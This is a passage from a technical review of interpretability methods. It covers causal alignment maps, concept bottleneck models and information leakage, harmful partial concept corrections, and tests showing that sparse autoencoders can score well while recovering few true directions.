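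The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so they also tried to train some. For the task with two names, they used several Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A flexible nonlinear map aligned the algorithm with models that had random weights, with 100% accuracy. These models could not do the task, so the fifth assumption did not hold and the result goes beyond what the theorem covers. The map also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest models after full training, which never learned the task.

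In a second task, a small network computed whether two comparisons, $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$, have the same truth value. Linear maps fitted the proposed algorithms much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest that the comparisons happen early in the network. This difference between layers disappeared with nonlinear maps. A randomly initialised network also exceeded 80%. One algorithm, which copies the first input before computing the answer, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too simple.

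Nonlinear probes have a similar problem, because they can compute the colour of an Othello disc from simpler information. Here, a flexible map can compute the algorithm's variable itself and supply the result to the model. The researcher does intervene on the model, but then credits it with a computation that the map performed.

Limiting $\phi$ to linear maps makes the test somewhat meaningful again, because the theorem no longer applies. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear maps, but they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so they too may learn part of the task. The restriction is also justified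 only if the network encodes the concept linearly, and whether it does is often what the researcher wants to find out.

Another check is to test the map on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. A map that had found a general variable for name order should have worked with any names. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network, where success cannot reflect anything the network has learned.

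Theoretical work also treats the choice of map as part of the claim. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can exist between the same two models, and its definition of a representation requires that linear maps of limited size connect it to the network's activations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows that a valid causal abstraction carries over to a reversible re-encoding of the network's variables, so a perfect causal match alone can't show which encoding the network itself uses.

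The modular addition result is less vulnerable to this objection. Nanda and colleagues read ten directions from the network's weights instead of training a flexible map to make their algorithm fit. They then fitted only five numbers to predict the network's scores for every pair of inputs.

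## Networks made to predict through human concepts

Researchers who intervene on an ordinary network may test the wrong concept, or credit the network with a computation that the intervention itself performed. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is built so that its hand-chosen concepts affect the answer, which seems to avoid both problems. But its concept scores might still measure something other than the concepts they are named after.

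In the first results, Koh and colleagues' CBMs matched or nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary networks, and generally gave better answers when people corrected mistaken concepts. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues examined such models with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, they showed that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. Heidemann and colleagues' network has the same fault, since it still predicted a bird's bill colour after they had erased the bill. In both cases, accuracy on concepts and answers was good, so it did not reveal the problem.

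### Why meaningless concepts can give accurate answers

Koh and colleagues' design needs concept labels for the training images, which few datasets have. Post-hoc CBMs instead get concept labels from a separate collection such as Broden, or from a vision-language model, which can score how well a phrase fits a picture. They add a small layer that turns an already trained network's activations into concept scores, and a small classifier that predicts the answer from those scores.

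Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether accuracy shows that these concepts are meaningful. They filled the concept layer with random weights, left it fixed and trained only the final classifier. A little linear algebra explains why this can work. Suppose each activation $a$ has $d$ numbers, but all activations lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions. Then

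$$a = Uz$$

where the $m$ columns of $U$ are directions at right angles that span the subspace, and $z$ lists the $m$ coordinates. A random layer $P$ takes $K$ weighted sums of the activation, or "readings":

$$c = Pa = PUz = Mz, \quad \text{with } M = PU$$

If $K$ is at least $m$, the columns of $M$ are linearly independent with probability 1, so only one $z$ fits the readings. The classifier can recover it, and with it the whole activation:

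$$z = (M^{\mathsf T}M)^{-1}M^{\mathsf T}c, \qquad a = Uz$$

It can then apply whatever rule the original network used.

In the toy bird classifier, the two photographs have activations (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Suppose the middle neuron is always the average of the other two, so the activations vary in only two dimensions. Two arbitrary readings, with weights (1, 2, 2) and (3, −1, 1), are then enough. An analyst could name them "crest" and "webbed feet". The yellow-bellied bird scores 4 and 5 on them, and the grey-bellied bird scores 6 and 1. If the original goldfinch score is the value of the first neuron, the new classifier can reproduce it exactly:

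$$\text{goldfinch} = \frac{6 \times \text{webbed feet} - \text{crest}}{13}$$

This correctly gives 2 for the first bird and 0 for the second. The model would be accurate, but its explanation ("goldfinch because of the webbed feet") would be nonsense.

Real activations don't fill a flat subspace exactly. But if they lie near a curved surface of $m$ dimensions, then by a known theorem, the number of random readings needed to nearly preserve the distances between activations grows in proportion to $m$ and only logarithmically with $d$. Recovering the activations from those readings may then require a nonlinear classifier.

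Schmalwasser and colleagues used a single linear layer as the classifier, and random readings still worked well. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck as the number of random readings increased. Post-hoc CBMs with concepts from a knowledge graph, a language model or Broden did only marginally better than the same number of random readings. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, bird photographs and the artificial Elements images.

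In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) ran a similar test with words. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score each image against random phrases from a dictionary, then trained a linear classifier on the scores. They compared these phrases with the same number of relevant concepts written by a language model.

| Images | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Relevant concepts | No bottleneck |
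|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

Relevant concepts added only one to three percentage points for everyday objects but 13 for the 200 bird species, so meaning can matter when the classes are hard to tell apart. A model may still use relevant concepts oddly. One CBM used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" when classifying a photograph of a cat.

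Wang and Paschke reduce the problem by arranging the classes in a tree and giving each branching point its own concepts. The network first sorts a picture of a cat as "animal" or "vehicle", and only the concepts along its path determine the final steps. On CIFAR-10, the tree reached 91.6% accuracy with relevant concepts and 76.5% with random phrases. The choice of words therefore matters more in the tree, but random phrases still do far better than the 10% expected from guessing.

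### Random words and concepts taken from the network

A concept's meaning can also become irrelevant to accuracy if its labels reveal the class. In VLG-CBM, an automated method, a language model lists concepts for each class, and an object detector looks for each concept only in pictures of the classes it was listed for. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random words. On birds, the model nearly matched the original network using only one or two concepts per prediction. If a word is marked as present only in pictures of goldfinches, the concept layer learns to recognise goldfinches, whatever the word is. When the detector checked every picture for every concept, accuracy fell substantially for both random words and real concepts.

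De Santis and colleagues also built bottlenecks from found concepts. Their method, M-CBM, trains an SAE on the original network's activations. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, names each latent and labels about 1,000 images for each name. A new concept layer learns from those labels, so the bottleneck doesn't use the latents themselves.

To compare methods fairly, De Santis and colleagues adjusted the classifiers until an average of five concepts were needed to account for 95% of the total absolute contribution to a class's score.

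| Method | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM (concepts found in the network) | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, checking every picture | 69.1% | 64.6% | not feasible |
| Label-free CBM (concepts written by a language model) | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

Concepts taken from the network gave the best bottlenecks, perhaps because some of the concepts a language model proposes are not visible or relevant. For the skin images, these included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". On birds, M-CBM was clearly more accurate with its real concepts than with random words only when explanations were short, with three to five contributing concepts. With ten or more, its accuracy was about the same with either.

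The concept layer also predicted its own concepts well on birds, with an AUC of 90.0% against 62.0% for VLG-CBM. De Santis and colleagues caution that GPT-4.1 supplied both the training and test labels. The score shows that the labels are consistent and learnable, but they may not be correct.

### Replacing the classifier with the true rule

A trained classifier can make up for bad concept scores, so its accuracy reveals little about them. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore replaced it with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts. In Elements, an object's colour, texture and shape determine its class, such as "red striped triangles". If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, applying this rule to them should give the right class.

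The task was to classify images of single objects into 36 classes, so guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The concept layer learned from several kinds of images and labels:

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Answer accuracy, trained classifier | Answer accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
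| Images of several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| The task's images, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| The task's images, labelled by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| The task's images, labelled by DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| The task's images, labelled by Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

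The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case. With the true rule, accuracy fell to 21% for concepts learned from abstract patterns. The layer had detected these concepts with 98% accuracy in other abstract patterns, but what it had learned failed on objects. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches for a given phrase, accuracy was barely above chance. That case is extreme because Grounding DINO was built for natural photographs, and Elements shows geometric shapes on white backgrounds.

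Concept accuracy is also a poor guide to these results. Concepts with 70% accuracy gave 99% correct answers, while others with 85% accuracy gave 4%. In the first case, the scores may all have been too high or too low but still ranked the right colour, texture and shape first. In the second, Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, which lowers accuracy only a little when most concepts are absent from any one image.

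Random label noise did little harm. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, a striped object still counts as striped three times out of four, so the best boundary between striped and plain objects stays in roughly the same place. Systematic errors can move it. A labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water would teach the layer to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues express this as a condition for a linear concept layer. Training on imperfect labels still gives the best possible layer if

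$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every neuron } j$$

where $\tilde c(x)$ is the label used, $c^*(x)$ is the true label and $f_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$.

They suggest ranking labellers by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO did slightly better on this measure than CLIP and DINOv3 (0.142, against 0.152 and 0.155), but its labels gave by far the worst results under the true rule. The correlation may help to diagnose a problem, but using it to choose among these three would have led to the wrong labeller.

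Their check for mismatched images worked better. They trained a classifier to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from the images in the task. The more accurately it separated the two sets, the larger the concept layer's errors were, with a correlation above 0.9. This check needs no concept labels for the task, so researchers can use it before trusting concepts learned from a collection such as Broden.

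Low similarity between concept vectors is weak evidence that a concept is wrong. In the table, the layer trained with random label noise was 98% accurate, but its vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the reference vectors, which came from true labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues had similarly found that two good detectors of the same concept can point in quite different directions.

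### What leaks through a concept score

Leakage is information in a concept's score that does not belong to the concept. Suppose a CBM gives every goldfinch a "yellow belly" score near 0.93 and every yellow warbler a score near 0.88. Both scores mean "yes", but the second decimal place identifies the species. Espinosa Zarlenga defines two kinds of leakage in terms of mutual information, $I$:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \qquad\qquad I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

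Here $C_i$ is the true label for a concept, $\hat C_i$ is the model's representation of it, such as a score, $Y$ is the answer and $C_j$ is another concept. In the first kind, the model's representation carries more information about the answer than the true label does, and in the second, it carries more information about another concept.

Leakage and wrongly learned concepts are separate faults. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiment, the layer trained on the task's own images predicted every concept correctly, yet the trained classifier used leaked information. The true rule uses no leaked information, but it fails when the concepts are wrong.

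Most researchers treat leakage as a defect, for three main reasons. A person who reads the concept scores can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Correcting a concept may erase or alter the leaked information and make the answer worse. The leaked information may also include shortcuts that fail in new settings, such as a background that happens to accompany a class.

### The case for allowing leakage

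Espinosa Zarlenga objects that concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A list without "scales" can't fully describe what makes an animal a reptile, so a model restricted to that list will make avoidable mistakes. Designers who want accuracy have to let the model use information outside the list, and they then need a way to do so without degrading the concepts.

The proposed answer is "benign leakage", which has two conditions. The extra part of the representation should contain whatever the inputs reveal about the answer that the listed concepts leave out. And the information about each concept should stay in the part that a correction replaces. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty during training:

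$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{error of } f(c, r)\big]$$

where $c$ is the list of true concept labels, $r$ is the extra information and $f$ is the final classifier. The penalty is low when the model answers well after someone has corrected every concept.

One experiment used the bird data with only 22 concepts. A strict CBM, with its two parts trained independently, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts, 500 extra unlabelled neurons and the new penalty identified 73.3%, and it predicted the concepts about as well (an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%). Correcting its predicted concepts also improved its accuracy, whereas several leaky models trained without the penalty gained almost nothing from corrections.

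Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each model's classifier used for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two strict CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the strict one. The named concepts therefore kept roughly the same role in the leaky model trained with the penalty.

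This comparison covers only the largest weights, but the 500 unlabelled neurons could each have a small weight and together determine many answers. The improvement of 26 percentage points must come mostly from information outside the 22 concepts, so the concepts explain only part of what the model does. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but argues that a strict CBM would account for the task just as incompletely and be much less accurate. That is a good reason to prefer the leaky model for identifying birds, but a weaker one for someone who needs to know exactly why the model gave an answer.

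### Partial corrections can do harm

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that the two conditions do not guarantee that corrections help. For any increase in squared error, there is an example in which correcting the concepts adds at least that much. In these examples the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are.

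Correcting a concept score can do harm because it leaves the extra information unchanged. Suppose a CBM often mistakes yellow bellies for grey ones in shaded photographs. Its classifier may have learned that "grey belly" together with signs of shade in the extra neurons means "goldfinch". If a birdwatcher corrects the belly to yellow, the classifier receives a combination that never occurred in training, and its answer may get worse.

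The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept. Few users would check 50 concepts for one photograph, so Verghese and colleagues studied partial corrections. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts, corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and measured the average error after each step.

With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all the concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the error rose above its starting value at some point along the way. They therefore added a second penalty for any step that makes the answer worse:

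$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \text{error after one more correction} - \text{error before it})\big]$$

With both penalties, the share of harmful sequences fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase fell by 92.6%. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%. Corrections did more harm when the concept list left out more information about the species, which is also when leakage is most needed.

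### Corrections on data with a known rule

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a correction fails because of the model, the labels or the choice of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial tasks in which the researchers control all three. In one, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", according to a known rule about their body parts. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy.

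The researchers trained a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) with the true concepts and with a list that annotators might make from the training images. For three automated lists, they used a label-free CBM. They then corrected every concept using its true value.

| Concept list | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| The true concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
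| Concepts listed from the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With the true concepts, a corrected CBM did better than the ordinary network. With the automated lists, correct information made its answers worse.

To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers. If a model gave a concept a score of 0.7, they changed the score to 1, which keeps the answer ("yes") but discards the exact number. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on information in the exact scores, and any correction removed it. This supports the usual case against leakage, although the models lacked the training penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept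 with a whole vector, lost almost no accuracy on the automated lists, partly because they needed corrections on only about 5% of the robots.

The second list in the table had no concept for four of the ten foot shapes, because its training images showed only the other six. With every listed concept corrected, the CBM was right about 92% of robots whose foot shape appeared in those images and 77% of robots whose foot shape did not. Three designs that were more flexible than the CBM could have passed on the missing information, but with this list none of them beat the ordinary network.

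The usefulness of corrections also depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong. A language model and a simulated expert each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly, but the expert's corrections brought 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

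In a second task, concepts helped even without corrections. A model had to check pictures of completed Sudoku boards, and it could pass a board to a person if it was unsure. It had to be 99% accurate on the boards it decided itself. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block was valid, and a board is valid only if all of these are. The CBM could decide 79.8% of the boards, and an ordinary network 2.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues think this is probably because the CBM learns each check separately from the rule that combines them.

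Even here, small errors add up. Blurrier pictures made each concept only a few percentage points less accurate, but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from a quarter to more than half. The CBM then decided 58.8% of the boards. Sudoku is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules supply a complete list of concepts.

### Concepts that conflict because another is missing

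A missing concept can also distort the relation between the listed concepts. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but descending into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both. Without the concept of depth, the two distances seem to contradict each other.

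Parisini and colleagues look for such conflicts by comparing two listed concepts with a found one. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be a CBM's vectors for the listed concepts, and let $d$ be the direction of an SAE latent. If both listed concepts oppose the latent, they should agree with each other, and if only one opposes it, they should disagree. The three are "frustrated" when the signs don't fit:

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(s(q_1,q_2)\big) \ne \operatorname{sign}\big(s(q_1,d)\; s(q_2,d)\big)$$

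In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so the left side is negative. Both distances also oppose depth, which gives two negative numbers whose product is positive.

The similarity $s$ is not the ordinary cosine. Parisini and colleagues train a small ordinary network on the same task and give more weight to the directions that affect its answer:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u^{\mathsf T} F v}{\sqrt{u^{\mathsf T} F u}\,\sqrt{v^{\mathsf T} F v}}, \qquad F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\, g g^{\mathsf T}$$

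Here $p$ is the network's probability for one of the two answers, and $g$ is the gradient of its score. The average is over inputs the network is uncertain about. If $g$ pointed the same way for every input, every similarity would be 1 or −1 and the signs would always fit. The test can therefore detect a conflict only if the network is sensitive to different directions on different inputs.

In 50 simulations of each geometry, frustration was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.005). The difference was not significant in the same test with ordinary cosines.

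For a simplified model in which all the concepts follow normal distributions, Parisini and colleagues also derive the best accuracy that the listed concepts allow:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma^2}}$$

$T_1$ is the strength of the evidence in the listed concepts, and $T_3$ is the strength of the missing evidence that can be inferred from the listed concepts through correlations. $T_2$ is positive when the two support each other and negative when they conflict. $T_4$ is the missing evidence that can't be inferred from the listed concepts, and $\sigma^2$ is noise. With $T_1$ at 1, $T_3$ at 0.25 and a denominator of 1, the best accuracy is about 81% if $T_2$ is 0.5 and about 65% if it is −0.5. In 600 simulated datasets, conflicting concepts likewise lowered the accuracy of CBMs, while ordinary networks did equally well whether the concepts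 conflicted or agreed.

Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. For detecting sarcastic headlines, they listed positive and negative sentiment but left out intensity. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both increase with intensity. For telling gulls from terns, they listed white upperparts and a gull-like shape, which tend to occur together. They left out a solid wing pattern, which is more common in birds with white upperparts and less common in birds with a gull-like shape.

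In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the original two. The model then learned different vectors for the concepts already on its list, and these conflicted less with the SAE's latents. The evidence is modest, with p = 0.049 in each task from ten rounds of cross-validation. The researchers had also picked the missing concepts because they knew these would conflict with the others. Discovering an unknown concept would be harder, since the test would identify an unnamed latent that someone would still have to interpret.

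## Testing automatically found concepts against random and known answers

Parisini and colleagues compared listed concepts with the latents of an SAE, which makes sense only if those latents correspond to something in the network. Researchers can use labels to show that a detector of "white throat" is wrong, but automatically found concepts come without labels, so they set up tests where they know what to expect. They put known directions into artificial data and check whether an SAE finds them, or they randomize part of an SAE and check whether its scores fall.

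### Many sets of directions fit the same activations

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "blue" by the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "square" by (0, 1). A blue circle produces the activation (0.8, 0.6), a red square produces (0, 1), and a blue square produces their sum, (0.8, 1.6).

Someone who sees only these activations can rebuild them exactly from the "blue" and "square" directions. The two neurons' own directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), work just as well, and so do countless other pairs. Reconstruction can't choose among them, so an SAE also needs its sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active latents:

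| Activation | "Blue" and "square" | The two neurons | "Blue", "square" and "blue square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | 2 | 2.4 | 1.79 |

The penalty correctly rules out the neurons. But it is lowest when a third latent, with the direction (0.45, 0.89), stands for blue squares, even though the layer only adds "blue" to "square". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger version of this example. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents, two of them active for each object. A large one might learn nine, one for each combination, because then only one has to be active for each object.

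Sparsity finds the right directions only under certain conditions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on a random sample of activations approaches the same directions as one trained on all of them as the amount of data grows. The conditions are that both SAEs have the same objective, there is enough data to estimate it, training gets close to the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same directions, apart from their order. Nobody can check the last condition directly for a language model, but if all four held, SAEs trained in the same way should learn nearly the same directions.

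### Different seeds and different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors, which determine when a latent fires, and once with the decoder vectors, which are the latents' directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

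The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Agreement fell as SAEs got larger or had more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with the standard ReLU and sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents. Earlier studies had reported over 90% agreement, but for smaller ReLU SAEs.

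Latents shared by both SAEs had better automated interpretability scores on average, but some that appeared in only one SAE also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, fired on characters inside longer, often non-English words. A researcher who trains one SAE and reads its latents will therefore miss patterns that would appear in an SAE trained with a different seed.

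Some of this disagreement may come from dividing the same information in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by Gerasimov and others in which the latents that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and lay in small subspaces that recurred across seeds. Similarly, in the two-neuron example, "blue" has no exact counterpart among the neurons, but both pairs of directions span the same plane. If real SAEs behave like this, claims about a group of latents are safer than claims about any one of them.

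The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Gemma 2 2B. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference SAE's, but only 2% of the latents had a strict match in the reference SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Interpretability scores did not rise steadily with data and were sometimes higher for the smaller samples. An SAE can therefore seem fully trained by the usual measures while most of its latents are still specific to that run.

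### What a larger SAE adds

A larger SAE might contain the smaller one's concepts plus some new ones. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with eight SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if a latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rose if the smaller SAE already represented that information, because the new latent duplicated it.

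Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 879 had a close match among the 768 in the smallest SAE and 657 did not. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, about twice the increase for the larger SAE.

Among the latents that did have a match, some broad ones split into narrower ones as the SAE grew, which earlier work had also described. But some latents in the larger SAE showed merging, each resembling several in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

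To break down such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE. The new SAE used about four of its 2,304 latents to rebuild each of the 49,152 original directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such components, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

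The components explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they don't fully account for "Einstein". The second SAE also relies on sparsity, so there is no more reason to consider its components basic than the latents it divides. There is stronger evidence that no single SAE size gives a complete list of indivisible concepts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

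### Recovering directions hidden in artificial data

Disagreement between SAEs shows that they can't all have found one correct list, but not how close any of them came. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this with artificial activations made from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation as

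$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if direction $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 directions were active at a time. The SAEs had every advantage, since the researchers gave them exactly 3,200 latents and set the target number of active latents to 20.

In the first test, every direction was equally common. Three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. TopK, the fourth design, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on active latents gives training fewer other solutions to settle on.

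The second test was more realistic, with some directions active on about 6% of inputs and others on about 3 in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three designs only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

The frequencies help explain how an SAE can rebuild so much from so few correct latents. In this setting, the most common 9% of directions account for roughly 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%, so an SAE loses little by missing the rest. That may not matter for summarising typical activations, but it would for finding a rare and dangerous behaviour. The equal reconstruction scores are a problem for either use, because they don't distinguish an SAE that finds 43% of the directions from one that finds 7%.

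Real concepts are also related to one another. For example, a dog is always an animal and never a bird. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with this structure, *SynthSAEBench*, using 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. They arranged 10,880 of the directions in trees, so that, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and at most one branch below each point can be active at a time. They also made some directions tend to occur together. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they assumed that SAEs for language models have fewer latents than the models have concepts.

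None of the five SAE designs fully recovered the directions. The researchers scored each latent as a detector of the direction it matched best, and the best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common directions, so the information was available in linear form, but the SAEs extracted it less well than the probes did. Because the researchers generated the data from directions, the SAEs' results can't be explained by concepts not being directions, as poor results on language models often are.

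Reconstruction could improve even as recovery got worse. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. They select latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. When the researchers put the same directions into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true directions less well. They were apparently using accidental overlaps to reconstruct the activation.

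The two groups disagree about which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last at both sparsity settings. They measured how close the nearest latent comes to each true direction, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched latents to directions one to one. The two groups also used different training settings. These benchmarks provide stronger evidence that good reconstruction can hide poor recovery than that any particular SAE design is best.

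### SAEs with random parts

Language models have no list of true directions to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made parts of an SAE random and trained the rest as usual. If a score measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful concepts, it should be much lower for the partly random versions. There were three:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, and training adjusts only when each latent fires.
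- The frozen encoder has random firing patterns, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder has directions that may move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

Each SAE had 73,728 latents and was trained on activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B over 500 million tokens. The researchers compared the SAEs on reconstruction and three other tests. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini used its own description of a latent to predict which of 100 new texts would activate it. For sparse probing, a classifier had to detect a concept such as sentiment from a single latent. For causal editing, the researchers replaced some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language.

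The headline results are close: 0.87 for the partly random SAEs against 0.90 for trained ones on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single random version achieved all of these. These are the averages of three runs for the BatchTopK design with 160 active latents:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
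| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The good probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the good editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained, so "match" is too strong a word for the overall result. Still, a gap of a few hundredths is far smaller than one would expect between a list of the model's concepts and a list of random directions.

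How surprising this is depends on what the random versions could still learn. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which training still fully determines when the decoder is frozen. The frozen decoder's random directions also carried some information about the data, because the researchers drew them to match the overall spread of real activations. The frozen encoder is the harder test for these two scores, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

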